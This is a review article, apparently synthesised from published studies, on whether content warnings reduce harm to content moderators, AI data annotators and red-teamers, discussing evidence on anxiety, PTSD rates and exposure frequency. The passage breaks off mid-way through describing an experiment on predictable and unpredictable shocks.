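# Do content warnings protect people who review disturbing material? Evidence for AI annotation and red-teaming

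## What content warnings are and who reviews disturbing material

A content warning is a notice that upcoming material may be disturbing. Broadcasters, film classifiers and university teachers have long used them. They now also appear at the start of many tasks in which AI companies pay people to label violent or hateful material, or to provoke a model into producing it. Psychologists began testing warnings in experiments only around 2018, mostly on students and people recruited online for a single session. The case for using warnings in paid review work has to rely heavily on those experiments.

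Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, describe a scenario in which a crowdworker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations". Crowdworkers take short paid tasks through an online platform, usually without employee benefits. This one expects to label the tone of ordinary chats, but the chats are messages to a suicide crisis hotline, some with graphic references to self-harm. After finishing, the worker writes to the task designer (the person who wrote and posted the task) that the messages brought on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and days of lost sleep, and that they would never have started if there had been a warning. They don't claim that a warning would have made the messages easier to read. The scenario is a composite of risks that journalists and academics have reported, so it illustrates a problem but doesn't show how common it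 is.

A trigger warning is a content warning for people whom the material may remind of past trauma. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) traces the practice to efforts to spare trauma survivors sudden reminders such as flashbacks, and notes that its use later widened to sparing anyone discomfort. Many authors use "trigger warning" and "content warning" as synonyms. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023), which pools earlier experiments, used a narrower definition. According to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, it counted only warnings that the content might stir memories or emotions tied to past experiences, and excluded general notices such as a PG-13 rating. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful* (Sanson and Garry, 2019) used the words "TRIGGER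 WARNING" followed by a plain statement that a story contained violence and death, which could equally appear at the top of an annotation task.

Risk disclosure means telling workers in advance what material a task contains and how it may affect them. Content warnings are one form of it, and they vary widely in how much they disclose. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a bare label such as "sensitive", a notice that names the category and medium, and a notice with examples and a severity scale.

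No common list of warning categories existed when Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues (2022) set out to build one in *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings*. They collected 2,209 warnings from 136 documents covering 32 countries and sorted them into 14 groups. Violence is the largest, followed by sex and then stigma, which covers racism, sexism and other hostility towards a group. Smaller groups include mental health, abuse, crime, death and flashing lights. Hate speech would mostly fall under stigma, and the hotline messages under mental health, which includes self-harm and suicide. The typology gives researchers and task designers a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show which categories do the most damage. The warnings came from ten sectors, none of which was paid content review.

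### Where a warning can stand

A job-level warning comes before someone takes a job. In December 2019 Accenture, which ran a moderation site for YouTube in Austin, Texas, sent workers a document titled "Acknowledgement". Newton (2020) reports in *YouTube moderators are being forced to sign a statement* that the document required workers to acknowledge that the job could cause PTSD, and that Accenture sent it four days after The Verge published an investigation into PTSD at the same site. The company told Gizmodo that it had always asked new hires to sign such documents. For people already working there, the December notice came after much of their exposure. Crowdworkers seldom have a job in this sense, so the nearest equivalent is a warning when they join a platform. Qian and colleagues showed workers a mock sign-up question about their willingness to see sensitive content, and few could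 recall a real platform asking them one.

A task-level warning comes before a batch of work. One task designer interviewed by Qian and colleagues opened with a consent question, and workers who answered no could withdraw without penalty. The platform Prolific prompts task designers to flag sensitive content when they set up a study and lets them add keywords.

An item-level warning precedes a single image or text, such as the blurred overlay that some social media platforms place over a graphic photograph. Sanson and Garry's experiments also used item-level warnings, each placed directly before one short story or one film clip. An annotation task more often has a single notice before a long run of items. By the fortieth item, the worker knows that something disturbing may come but not whether it will come next, and an experiment with one warning and one clip does not reproduce that situation.

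### Who does the work

Annotators label or rate data and model outputs. They may mark sexual content in images, decide whether a comment is bullying, or write toxic sentences for a training set. Of the 23 task designers Qian and colleagues interviewed, 17 had posted tasks involving hate speech, 11 harassment and bullying, and 9 violent and graphic content. Some xAI staff who review the company's chatbot output told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

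Red-teamers try to make an AI model produce harmful output so that developers can fix the fault. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the work into steps. The red-teamer takes on a persona, such as a harasser or a trafficker, invents a plan that person might follow, and then judges what the model returns. Some first have to study real extremist groups to imitate them. Red-teamers therefore help create the disturbing material they read, which makes it harder to say in advance what a warning should cover.

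Content moderators decide whether users' posts break a platform's rules. They are the best-studied group doing comparable work, and researchers have documented PTSD among them. They handle graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse, which closely match the categories in red-teaming. Moderation and AI work can also overlap without the worker's knowledge. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) describes moderators who spent years looking at the worst of social media without being told what the work was for, and its headline presents them as people sacrificed to train AI.

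Terms of employment vary as much as the tasks. Some red-teamers are salaried staff with job security, though Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse a request. Others work for outside vendors, often overseas, or come from crowdsourcing platforms. Anthropic enlisted several hundred crowdworkers for an early project, and more than 2,000 people volunteered at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that underpaid workers in Kenya still do AI training, moderation and sex-chatbot work, and that some have organised through the Data Labelers Association. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid tier of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*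 lists low wages, sudden loss of access to work and a lack of mental health protections among data workers' complaints. These differences affect what a warning can do, because a worker who cannot afford to lose a task is less free to stop than a student who can close a browser window.

### What a warning might do

Sevincer and colleagues write that trigger warnings are meant to help people prepare emotionally for material or avoid it. For paid work, it helps to consider four possible effects separately, because a warning could achieve one but not the others.

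A content warning might change how people feel before the material appears. Anxiety felt between the warning and the material is called anticipatory anxiety, and it is itself a harm. A warning that causes this anxiety would reduce harm overall only if it also had a larger benefit, such as sparing the person a worse shock or giving them time to prepare.

A warning might also reduce distress during or after exposure, but only if the person has a way to manage the emotion and enough time to use it. Sanson and Garry cite an experiment in which people told to reappraise a disgusting film as they watched had weaker responses than people who merely watched or who hid their feelings. But a typical warning gives no such instructions, only notice that something unpleasant is coming. Sanson and Garry also explain why warnings might increase distress. People might take the warning as a cue to feel worse,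 much as patients told about a drug's side effects report more of them. For people who review disturbing material, any benefit would also have to persist with repetition.

Many people expect content warnings to work through avoidance, where the warned person skips the material or stops looking. This protects people if they can tell from the warning what would upset them and then turn away. Critics argue that habitual avoidance conflicts with established treatments for trauma. In paid review, someone usually still has to judge the skipped image, so total harm falls only if the image goes to someone better able to bear it or if no person has to view it.

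Finally, a warning might let people refuse the work, which is what the hotline worker wanted. To do so, they need a description accurate enough to act on before they have committed time, and they need to be able to refuse without losing much. One task designer interviewed for *Locating Risk* told workers they could leave midway without negative consequences, yet those who left lost their pay. A warning that supports a real choice may be worth giving even if those who stay feel no better for it. The experimental literature offers little evidence on refusal. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet sorted outcomes into feelings beforehand, feelings afterwards, avoidance, and comprehension of the material, and turning down a paid job fits none of these well.

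### How studies measure distress

Most experiments ask people how they feel. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well words such as "distressed" describe them at that moment. Ratings of the ten negative words add up to a score between 10 and 50. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI) has a "state" form that measures current anxiety, with 20 statements and a total score between 20 and 80. Its "trait" form measures how anxious a person generally is. Both questionnaires are quick and reasonably reliable, but they depend on self-report, so a warning that leads people to expect distress could raise their scores partly by changing how closely they monitor themselves.

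An intrusion is an unwanted, involuntary memory of the material. After the story or film, Sanson and Garry had people read a dull article about atoms or cells for about three minutes and press a key whenever they had an intrusion. Participants then completed the Impact of Event Scale, on which people rate how often statements about intrusions, such as "Pictures about it popped into my mind", and statements about trying to avoid the memory had been true. Some researchers use a moderation simulation, a laboratory task in which volunteers judge graphic images against platform rules. This is closer to the job, though a volunteer's exposure ends with the session.

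None of these scores is a diagnosis. Low mood and a few intrusive memories after a violent film are ordinary, and most people who have them never develop a disorder. PTSD requires a pattern of symptoms that lasts more than a month and causes serious distress or disrupts daily life. Gillespie and colleagues note that repeated exposure through work can count as the traumatic event. Most of the warning experiments took place in one session and measured people immediately, so they can detect a passing rise in distress but cannot show whether warnings prevent illness.

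Surveys of workers usually rely on symptom questionnaires, which count anyone who scores above a cut-off as positive. In a diagnostic interview, a trained clinician asks when the symptoms began, what they relate to and how far they disrupt the person's life. The two methods can produce very different rates. Suppose 10 of 100 workers have a disorder, and a questionnaire picks up 8 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 who are well. The 26% who score above the cut-off would overstate the true rate of 10%, but the questionnaire would still be useful for finding people who may need help.

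### Reading an effect size

Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out individual scores are). Bridgland, Jones and Bellet pooled studies of how warnings affect people's feelings before they see the material and estimated d = 0.43, with warned people more distressed. On an anxiety scale with a standard deviation of 5 points, the warned group would average about 2 points higher (0.43 × 5). The two groups' scores would still overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen warned person would be more anxious than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

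An estimate also needs a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the same result, Life in Mind, an Australian mental health site that summarised the meta-analysis, gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.77, or about half a point to nearly 4 points in the 5-point example. The whole interval is above zero, so the evidence favours some increase, but the average increase could be barely noticeable or fairly large. An interval that includes zero is much more informative if it is narrow. One from −0.05 to 0.05 would rule out any sizeable effect, while one from −0.6 to 0.6 would leave open a sizeable effect in either direction.

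How large an effect must be to matter is partly a judgement. Sanson and Garry planned their samples around d = 0.4, following a published convention for the smallest effect of practical significance. That threshold seems fair for a student who reads one upsetting story, but less so for a worker who sees warnings all week. Bridgland and colleagues raised the possibility that small effects accumulate over time, which single-session experiments cannot test.

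## How much harm the work does and what predicts it

Under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, exposure through work can count as the traumatic event behind PTSD if it is repeated or extreme and involves distressing details of what happened to other people. One example is police officers going through evidence of child abuse. The manual excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures unless it is part of the person's work, so a moderator who reviews videos of killings may qualify. Most people exposed to potentially traumatic events do not develop PTSD. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 4% do.

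Many researchers study secondary traumatic stress, a broader category than PTSD. It refers to PTSD-like symptoms, such as intrusive thoughts and being constantly on guard, in people who encounter others' suffering through their jobs. Vicarious trauma overlaps with it but also includes a change in how people see themselves and the world. For example, a moderator might come to believe that most strangers are dangerous without having PTSD. Surveys of "secondary trauma" therefore identify more people than diagnostic interviews for PTSD would.

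### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

Gauthier and colleagues used both methods in two studies that ran from June 2021 to August 2024 with funding from Microsoft. For the first study, they emailed moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines who worked for contractors linked to a major technology company. The 166 people in the final sample spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had reviewed child abuse content. On questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the one for depression. More than two-thirds reported at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches or stomach problems. Participants recalled an average of about 13 work-related intrusions in the previous two weeks.

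The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8%, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 moderators who reported a qualifying trauma. The lower figure is their share of all 166 moderators, so it is the right one for estimating how many moderators are affected.

The second study, in the Seattle area, was smaller but had a comparison group. It compared 19 moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who had similar incomes and hours but did not expect to see disturbing material in their jobs. At the start and again three months later, everyone filled in the questionnaires and trained interviewers assessed them.

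More of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire cut-offs than were diagnosed in the interviews. Five (26.3%) scored above the cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. Eight (42.1%) scored above the cut-off for depression, while the interviewers found a current mood disorder in three. In the comparison group of office workers who never see graphic material, 15.4% scored above the PTSD cut-off and 30.8% above the one for depression, and neither rate differed significantly from the moderators'.

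Gauthier and colleagues report a very large difference between moderators and a comparison group in interviewer-rated PTSD severity (d = 1.50), but both groups scored low. On a scale from 0 to 80, the moderators averaged 5.61 and the comparison group 0.04. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and they counted one such person among the 26 comparison workers, although about two-thirds of that group had reported a trauma on the questionnaire. One score of 1 and 25 scores of 0 would give the comparison group's average. The effect size therefore mostly reflects whether people had an event to be rated on, and it is a poor guide to how ill the moderators were. The groups did not differ significantly in self-reported PTSD severity.

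The evidence on depression is somewhat better, but the numbers are very small. Three of 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 comparison workers, which the paper reports as an eightfold risk. One more or one fewer case would change that ratio a lot. Eleven moderators (57.9%) had a history of major depression, compared with seven comparison workers (26.9%), but some of those episodes may have come before the job. After three months, the two groups no longer differed on depression. More comparison workers than moderators reported hazardous drinking (38.5% compared with 10.5%).

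Nobody assessed these moderators before they started the work, so the study cannot show that the work made them ill. People with a history of depression may be more likely to take or keep such jobs, and people in distress may be more likely to answer an email about mental health. The comparison group could bias the result in the opposite direction, because customer support is also stressful and the moderators might have looked worse next to a calmer group. Gauthier and colleagues say that their findings are not causal. The study does support the narrower conclusion that symptoms are common among moderators and that diagnosable PTSD is much less common than questionnaire scores suggest.

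### Who is worst affected

Gauthier and colleagues also looked for characteristics that went with worse symptoms. Their standardised coefficients give the change in symptoms, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation rise in a predictor, with the other predictors in the model held constant. Negative automatic thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", had the strongest and most consistent link, with coefficients from 0.39 to 0.74 across the two samples and the two outcomes, PTSD and depression. Life stress over the past month came next (0.27 to 0.55). Avoidant coping, which includes denial, giving up and using alcohol or drugs to get by, had coefficients of 0.30 to 0.34 where the link was statistically significant. Moderators who thought their workplace took well-being seriously had less depression (−0.16 and −0.32), but this belief had no clear link with PTSD.

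Hours per day spent on distressing material predicted neither outcome, but the moderators' hours varied too little to test properly whether more exposure does more harm. The most common answer was two hours a day in the international sample and three in the American one, possibly because employers capped exposure.

In the international sample, once the model included the other work factors, symptoms were significantly linked to distress about the worst intrusion (coefficients of 0.49 for PTSD and 0.36 for depression) but not to the number of intrusions. If two moderators both saw an image come back ten times in a fortnight, the one who found this frightening would tend to have more symptoms than the one who was not bothered by it. The distress could equally be a consequence of being unwell.

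At the three-month follow-up, people who had started with more negative thoughts had more severe PTSD symptoms (0.64) and depression (0.68). Avoidant coping also predicted both, but conditions at work predicted neither. Although the predictors were measured first, these results don't establish causes because the models did not include people's symptoms at the start. People who were already depressed and stayed depressed would produce the same pattern. The PTSD models also used data from only about two dozen people. The strongest link, between negative thoughts and depression, may partly reflect overlap between the two measures, since often thinking "I'm a loser" is close to a symptom of depression.

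### Frequency of exposure

Surveys in which exposure varied more provide better evidence on it. For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and encouraged them to pass the survey on. They measured distress with the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40.

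Of the 213 moderators who began this survey, 188 completed the CORE-10 and 167 finished every part. The share who scored above the point that separates clinical from non-clinical samples was 53.0%, which is the better summary of how many had a worrying level of distress. Later papers seem to conflict because some cite 188 people and 93.1%, while others cite 167 people and 53%. The 93.1% counts everyone outside the narrow "healthy" band, including many who scored below the clinical cutoff, so it is misleading if readers take it as a rate of illness.

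Moderators who saw distressing material every day had significantly higher distress and secondary trauma than those who saw it less than monthly. When Spence and colleagues accounted for support from colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks, the link with exposure was no longer statistically significant. They took this as a sign that a good working environment protects people. That may be true, but distress may also make people see their colleagues as less supportive and feel guiltier about breaks, and a survey at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

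Nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation to that survey and ignored it, and those who were suffering had more reason to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, addressed this by surveying a single international firm that provides moderation for the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 (80%) took part. They were younger than the first group, more often male and mostly based in Asia. Distress was lower but still common. In this survey, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 34.6% in the first, and about a third had scores associated with clinical depression, compared with nearly half.

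This survey also found more distress among moderators with more exposure. Those who met distressing material daily averaged 16.87 on the CORE-10, compared with 12.67 for those who met it weekly or monthly and 12.32 for those who met it less often. Almost all of the difference is between the daily group and the other two, although Spence and DeMarco call it a dose-response effect, which suggests that distress rises steadily with exposure. The daily group scored 4.68 points above the least exposed group, an effect size of about 0.65 given the sample's standard deviation of 7.21. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.09 to 8.27, but excludes zero. The objection that only unhappy moderators replied applies much less to this survey.

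Coping was also related to distress in this study. Moderators who relied on avoidant coping tended to have more distress, and those who dealt directly with problems tended to have less. Spence and DeMarco link coping that focuses on managing emotions to less distress in one passage and more in another, so their study doesn't settle how the two are related. They also found moderators who saw distressing material daily and still had low distress scores. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved, which fits the suspicion that customer support was a demanding job to compare moderation with in the Seattle study.

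### Moderators in Africa

The highest distress scores in these surveys come from moderators in Africa. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 people who had moderated mainly for Meta or TikTok, and interviewed 15 of them. The average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the average at Spence and DeMarco's company. About 55% had at least "moderate-to-severe" distress, compared with 24.4% in Spence and DeMarco's paper. That gap understates the difference, because the 24.4% includes people with moderate distress and the 55% does not.

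Differences in exposure and job status, rather than region, may explain much of that difference. About two-thirds of the African respondents saw distressing material several times a day, whereas fewer than a third of Spence and DeMarco's sample saw it daily. Most of the African sample had also left moderation, and former moderators were worse off than current ones. In the closest available comparison, between current moderators with heavy exposure, TikTok moderators in Africa averaged 17.2 and the daily-exposure group at Spence and DeMarco's company averaged 16.87. These averages are nearly the same, but the comparison is too rough to rule out a real regional difference.

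Recruitment is another problem. Abdelkadir and colleagues distributed flyers in online groups of moderators while some moderators were suing platforms and outsourcing companies, and they excluded current Meta moderators for fear that employers would be watching them. The baseline also affects how alarming these scores look. Spence and DeMarco cite a general-population average of 4.7, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. The average of 10.69 at Spence and DeMarco's company is more than double the first figure but close to the second. The African average is high compared with either.

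Abdelkadir and colleagues' statistical model also links more frequent exposure to greater distress. Each step up a seven-level scale, from rare exposure to several times a day, was associated with 0.9 more points of distress, or about 5.4 points from the lowest level to the highest. That is close to the 4.68-point gap in the company survey, even though the workers and their circumstances were very different. Unemployed former moderators scored 4.1 points higher than those who had found other jobs, a difference about three-quarters as large as that between the lowest and highest exposure levels.

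Former TikTok moderators averaged 21.1, compared with 17.2 for current ones. Abdelkadir and colleagues attribute the difference to lasting damage from the work, and several interviewees described fears that continued after they left. One father had become afraid of blood and overprotective of his small daughter. But the most distressed workers may be the first to leave, and lost income may explain part of the gap.

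The interviews are most useful on topics that the questionnaires did not cover. Some job advertisements described the work as "customer service" or "translation". One former TikTok moderator learned the real task on the first day of training, after signing the contract, and another said that the training videos contained no violence. Many workers had moved to another country for the job and could not afford to move back. Some had their work permits expire while the employer's application for a longer one stalled, so they feared the police and could not visit their families. Workers also described low pay, constant monitoring, official breaks that they mostly could not take, and non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from talking about what they had seen. They did not trust company counsellors to keep their conversations private.

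Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each of these conditions is, but they make it hard to attribute all of the distress to the images. The findings also matter for AI work because, as Abdelkadir and colleagues note, moderators in Kenya later labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer.

### Measurements on AI work itself

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked annotators about their well-being in two projects a year apart and got very different answers. In the first, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), contractors judged whether passages written by language models were toxic. After their first 100 annotations, and then roughly every two and three-quarter hours, they were asked whether the task had harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without negative language. Based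 on each person's most negative answer, 62% found it more harmful (30.2% "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more"), 26.4% found it about the same, and 11.3% found it less harmful.

These annotators had more protection than most crowdworkers. They were paid for their time rather than per item, they could mix the task with others, and they could opt out, which some did. Welbl and colleagues also limited passages that an automatic classifier scored as highly toxic to 30% of the total. The 62% figure therefore comes from people who were willing to do the task under fairly good conditions. Still, an answer of "a bit more" casually compares two tasks and does not measure symptoms, let alone establish a disorder.

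The second project trained Sparrow, a chatbot that people tried to trick into breaking a set of rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (DeepMind, 2022) reports that 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) described a worse effect on their well-being after rating conversations. After sessions in which people tried to trick the chatbot, the figure was 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%). These sessions were effectively red-teaming, so on its face the result is reassuring.

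The material behind the 6% figure was far milder than the material behind the 62% figure a year earlier, so better worker protection may not explain the fall. Many of Sparrow's rules had nothing to do with abuse. The rule with the most ratings, about 4,300, forbade the chatbot to claim feelings or emotions, and others dealt with medical advice, repetition and staying on topic. Seven rules covered hate, insults, threats, sexual aggression and similar abuse. They account for about 3,500 of the 27,500 or so ratings that DeepMind used to train its rule-checking model, and raters judged that Sparrow had broken them in 9% to 15% of those cases. Raters therefore found clear abuse of these kinds by the chatbot in less than 2% of all ratings. The people probing Sparrow could also be abusive, but the average conversation was probably dull.

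The two studies also counted answers differently. Welbl and colleagues surveyed most people repeatedly and kept only each person's worst answer. If an annotator had a 10% chance of reporting a worse effect in any one survey, the chance of reporting one at least once in five surveys would be 41%. DeepMind's figure for the provoking sessions is a share of all surveys, so in the same example it would stay at 10%. For both reasons, the 2022 results cannot show that rating abusive text had become safer. They suggest that adversarial testing is tolerable when the model seldom produces anything terrible.

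*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) studied people with longer and heavier exposure, surveying 67 workers and interviewing 22 between June and August 2023. Most of those surveyed were full-time employees, and many did more than one job: 51 moderated content, 36 labelled data and 9 did red-teaming. On average they rated their sleep between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Worse sleep correlated moderately with more weekly exposure (0.36) and with longer stretches of work without a break (0.43). These results agree with the surveys that measured frequency of exposure, although poor sleepers may simply remember their work as longer and harder than it was.

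Zhang and colleagues' interviewees described effects that a sleep rating would not capture. One worker had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers talk, and then help the team work through the material. Others said they felt guilty outside working hours or couldn't watch violent television. Some red-teamers felt worse about themselves as they got better at making a model produce harmful output, which may be a difference between acting out harm and viewing it. Nine survey respondents are too few to establish how often this happens.

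These AI measurements are all at least three years old. Red-teaming was not yet an established full-time profession in mid-2023, and the red-teamers in the AURA survey had a median exposure of 15 hours a week, in stretches of about an hour and a half. Someone who now does the work all day may have an experience closer to a moderator's, so the more recent moderator studies are a reasonable guide to heavy AI review work. Sparrow's results apply better to light or occasional testing.

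### Which of these causes a warning could change

A warning could most plausibly help by narrowing the gap between what people expect from the work and what they encounter. Several workers in the AURA interviews wanted to know before starting what the tasks involved, what kinds of material they would see and how it might affect them. One interviewee in the African study worried about applicants with existing mental health problems who did not know what they were joining. An honest job-level warning would give such applicants a chance to stay away and avoid the exposure completely.

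How much of the total harm this would prevent is unknown. None of the surveys tested whether people who were misled at the start were worse off than people who knew what was coming. How much the work surprises people also seems to vary a lot between workplaces. When Zhang and colleagues took their findings to workshops with 14 content workers, inaccurate expectations about the toll of the work were among the problems participants endorsed least. One said they had known exactly what they were signing up for, but still thought the descriptions given to new applicants were poor.

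Item-level and task-level warnings also appeal to workers as a way to prepare themselves. Some African moderators wanted software to sort material by type and show them what was in the queue. Workers in the AURA survey rated the usefulness of automatic warnings at 3.9 out of 5 on average, among the highest scores for any tool. These opinions deserve weight because they come from people who know the work well, but they don't show whether warnings reduce distress.

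Frequency of exposure is harder for a warning to change. The company survey and the African survey both link frequent exposure to more distress, and a notice at the top of a batch does not change the number of disturbing items in it. The notice reduces exposure only if the worker can act on it by skipping items, switching tasks or leaving. Skipping an image, or passing a video to a colleague and talking about why, differs from the avoidant coping that predicted worse symptoms, which meant things like denial and drinking.

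Risk disclosure might also affect how people respond to intrusions. Distress about intrusions tracked symptoms more closely than the number of intrusions did, so telling new workers that unwanted images are common and usually fade could help. It could also lead them to watch for intrusions and worry about each one. The surveys don't show which effect disclosure has.

A warning can't change most of the remaining predictors. A notice about graphic violence doesn't relieve stress at home or a long habit of thinking badly of oneself, and it doesn't stop a manager from punishing breaks or a counsellor from repeating confidences. A moderator who has moved to Nairobi on a short work permit may read an accurate warning on the first morning of training and still be unable to refuse the work because they can't afford a flight home.

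## Before the material appears: anxiety and surprise

Content warnings tend to make people more anxious in the moments that follow. Psychologists have found this more consistently than any other effect of warnings. Yet journalists and investigators who check graphic footage for a living say the worst images are the ones they had no chance to prepare for. Both could be true if a warning makes the next few moments worse but lets people relax the rest of the time. Experiments with electric shocks and unpleasant pictures give that idea some support.

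### The anxiety a warning causes

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet's pooled estimate for anticipatory anxiety (d = 0.43, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.77) comes from five studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. Life in Mind also gives the interval for distress after the material appears. That interval comes from nine studies and is less than a quarter as wide. The smaller number of studies would explain only a small part of the difference in width, so unless the five studies were very small, their results probably varied a lot. The increase in anxiety may therefore range from very small to considerable, depending on the warning.

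People's expectations about warnings could explain part of the effect. Sevincer and colleagues asked students whether a warning would increase their own negative feelings beforehand, and 60% agreed while 29% disagreed. A participant who believes this may report more anxiety because it seems like the natural answer. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* notes that the meta-analysis also accepted studies that measured heart rate, which people can't easily adjust to fit their beliefs.

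The anxiety occurs even when nothing horrible follows the warning. *Is forewarned forearmed?* (Bridgland, 2021) tested warnings on ambiguous or neutral photographs. People went through an anxious period after reading the warning, but it made little difference to how they reacted to the photographs. An annotator might likewise become anxious after a warning about a batch that turns out to be harmless.

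People also don't seem to use the anxious period to prepare themselves for the material, according to the thesis. Bridgland told the Association for Psychological Science that people need more strategies, because a label alone doesn't equip them to cope.

The pooled figure doesn't show how long the anxiety lasts, because researchers measured it after the warning and before the material appeared. An annotator who reads a warning 90 minutes before the first disturbing item might stay anxious the whole time or forget the warning within minutes.

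*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings with different wording. In one experiment, described by Setionago (2026) in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, the researchers randomly divided 143 healthy adults into three groups. One group read a detailed warning that described the violence in a film and mentioned possible reactions, such as anxiety or intrusive memories. Another read only that the content might be distressing, and a control group saw a standard age restriction. Everyone rated their anxiety before and after watching 12 minutes of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident, then kept a diary of unwanted memories for three days.

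Neither warning made people less anxious before the film. The experiment is a weaker test of whether the warnings made people more anxious. With about 48 people in each group, a comparison between two groups would detect an effect of 0.43 only a little over half the time. The age restriction also gave the control group a hint of what was coming, which would make any effect of the warnings look smaller.

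### What newsroom staff say about surprise

Checking eyewitness footage resembles annotation more than watching a single film does. Journalists and human rights investigators search social media for images of attacks and killings, watch them repeatedly to check whether they are genuine, and remove what is too graphic to publish. In *Making Secondary Trauma a Primary Issue*, Dubberley, Griffin and Bal (2015) surveyed 122 journalists and 87 human rights and humanitarian workers who use such footage, recruited mainly through managers and social media. More than half of respondents saw traumatic footage at least several times a week.

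The researchers then interviewed 38 people, including desk staff and senior managers. Some had volunteered at the end of the survey, and the researchers approached others because they or their employers worked heavily with eyewitness footage. The team had planned 60 interviews but stopped early because people were giving similar answers.

More than three quarters of the interviewees, or at least 29 people, said that graphic images affected them more when they had no time to prepare. That figure comes from First Draft's *New research details full impact of graphic images on newsrooms* (2015), which covered Dubberley's presentation of the findings. A third of the survey respondents came across unexpectedly distressing footage at least once a week.

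As one senior editor arrived at the office early in the morning, a colleague rushed over with the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned. The editor cried all evening and explained that "the guards haven't gone up" when there is no time to prepare. A human rights worker expected blood and killings in some torture videos from Nigeria but did not expect the torturers to use hot liquid, which made the videos harder to watch. A general warning about violence would only have told this person what they already expected.

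Advance notice gave interviewees time to brace themselves and let them control how they watched, or avoid watching at all. One investigator breathes more deeply, has a glass of water and watches the video in parts. Many found sound especially distressing, and one journalist keeps the volume low and the headphones off when opening some links. At one organisation, staff flag distressing files on the video system, including footage without gore, such as a man weeping for his dead son. An editor elsewhere emails colleagues to ask them not to open certain files unless they have to. An experiment participant who has to watch a whole film has few of these options, which may partly explain why experiments and interviews give such different impressions of warnings.

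These accounts are good evidence that surprise feels bad, but they can't show that a warning would have helped. Nobody can watch the same clip for the first time both with and without a warning. The clips that surprised people may also have been worse than the ones they expected. Colleagues can label massacre footage they have already watched, whereas a video from an unknown sender can show anything. One journalist trying out a desktop version of WhatsApp opened a video that turned out to show child sexual abuse. Even with a warning, that video would probably have been among the worst things the journalist saw.

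People may remember a clip as a surprise partly because it upset them so much. The interviewers also asked people what made footage more traumatic, so the answers are people's own explanations. To separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the clip, researchers would have to show the same clips with and without warnings, assigned at random.

### How a warning can also signal safety

If colleagues reliably flag graphic footage, an unflagged file is probably safe to open and the worker can relax. If nobody flags anything, any file might contain graphic footage. Psychologists call this idea the safety-signal hypothesis. Grillon, Baas and colleagues (2004), in *Anxious Responses to Predictable and Unpredictable Aversive Events*, explain it in terms of learning. When a cue always comes before danger, a person or animal learns that the absence of the cue means safety. Without a cue, there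 is no sign of safety either, so anxiety continues throughout.

The hypothesis could explain the findings of both the experiments on warnings and the newsroom interviews. It predicts that anxiety will rise when a warning appears and fall when there is no warning. An experiment with one warning and one film can measure only the rise, because participants have no unflagged items during which to relax. An editor who opens many files a day would experience both the rise and the fall.

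Grillon and colleagues tested the idea on 72 healthy volunteers. Half received electric shocks to the wrist, at a level they found very annoying but not painful, and half received blasts of air to the throat. Each session was divided into two-minute blocks, and volunteers knew from a message which kind of block they were in. Safe blocks had no shocks or blasts. In predictable blocks, they came only when a coloured shape was on the screen, and in unpredictable blocks they could come at any time. Predictable and unpredictable blocks had the same number of shocks or blasts, so only the warning differed.

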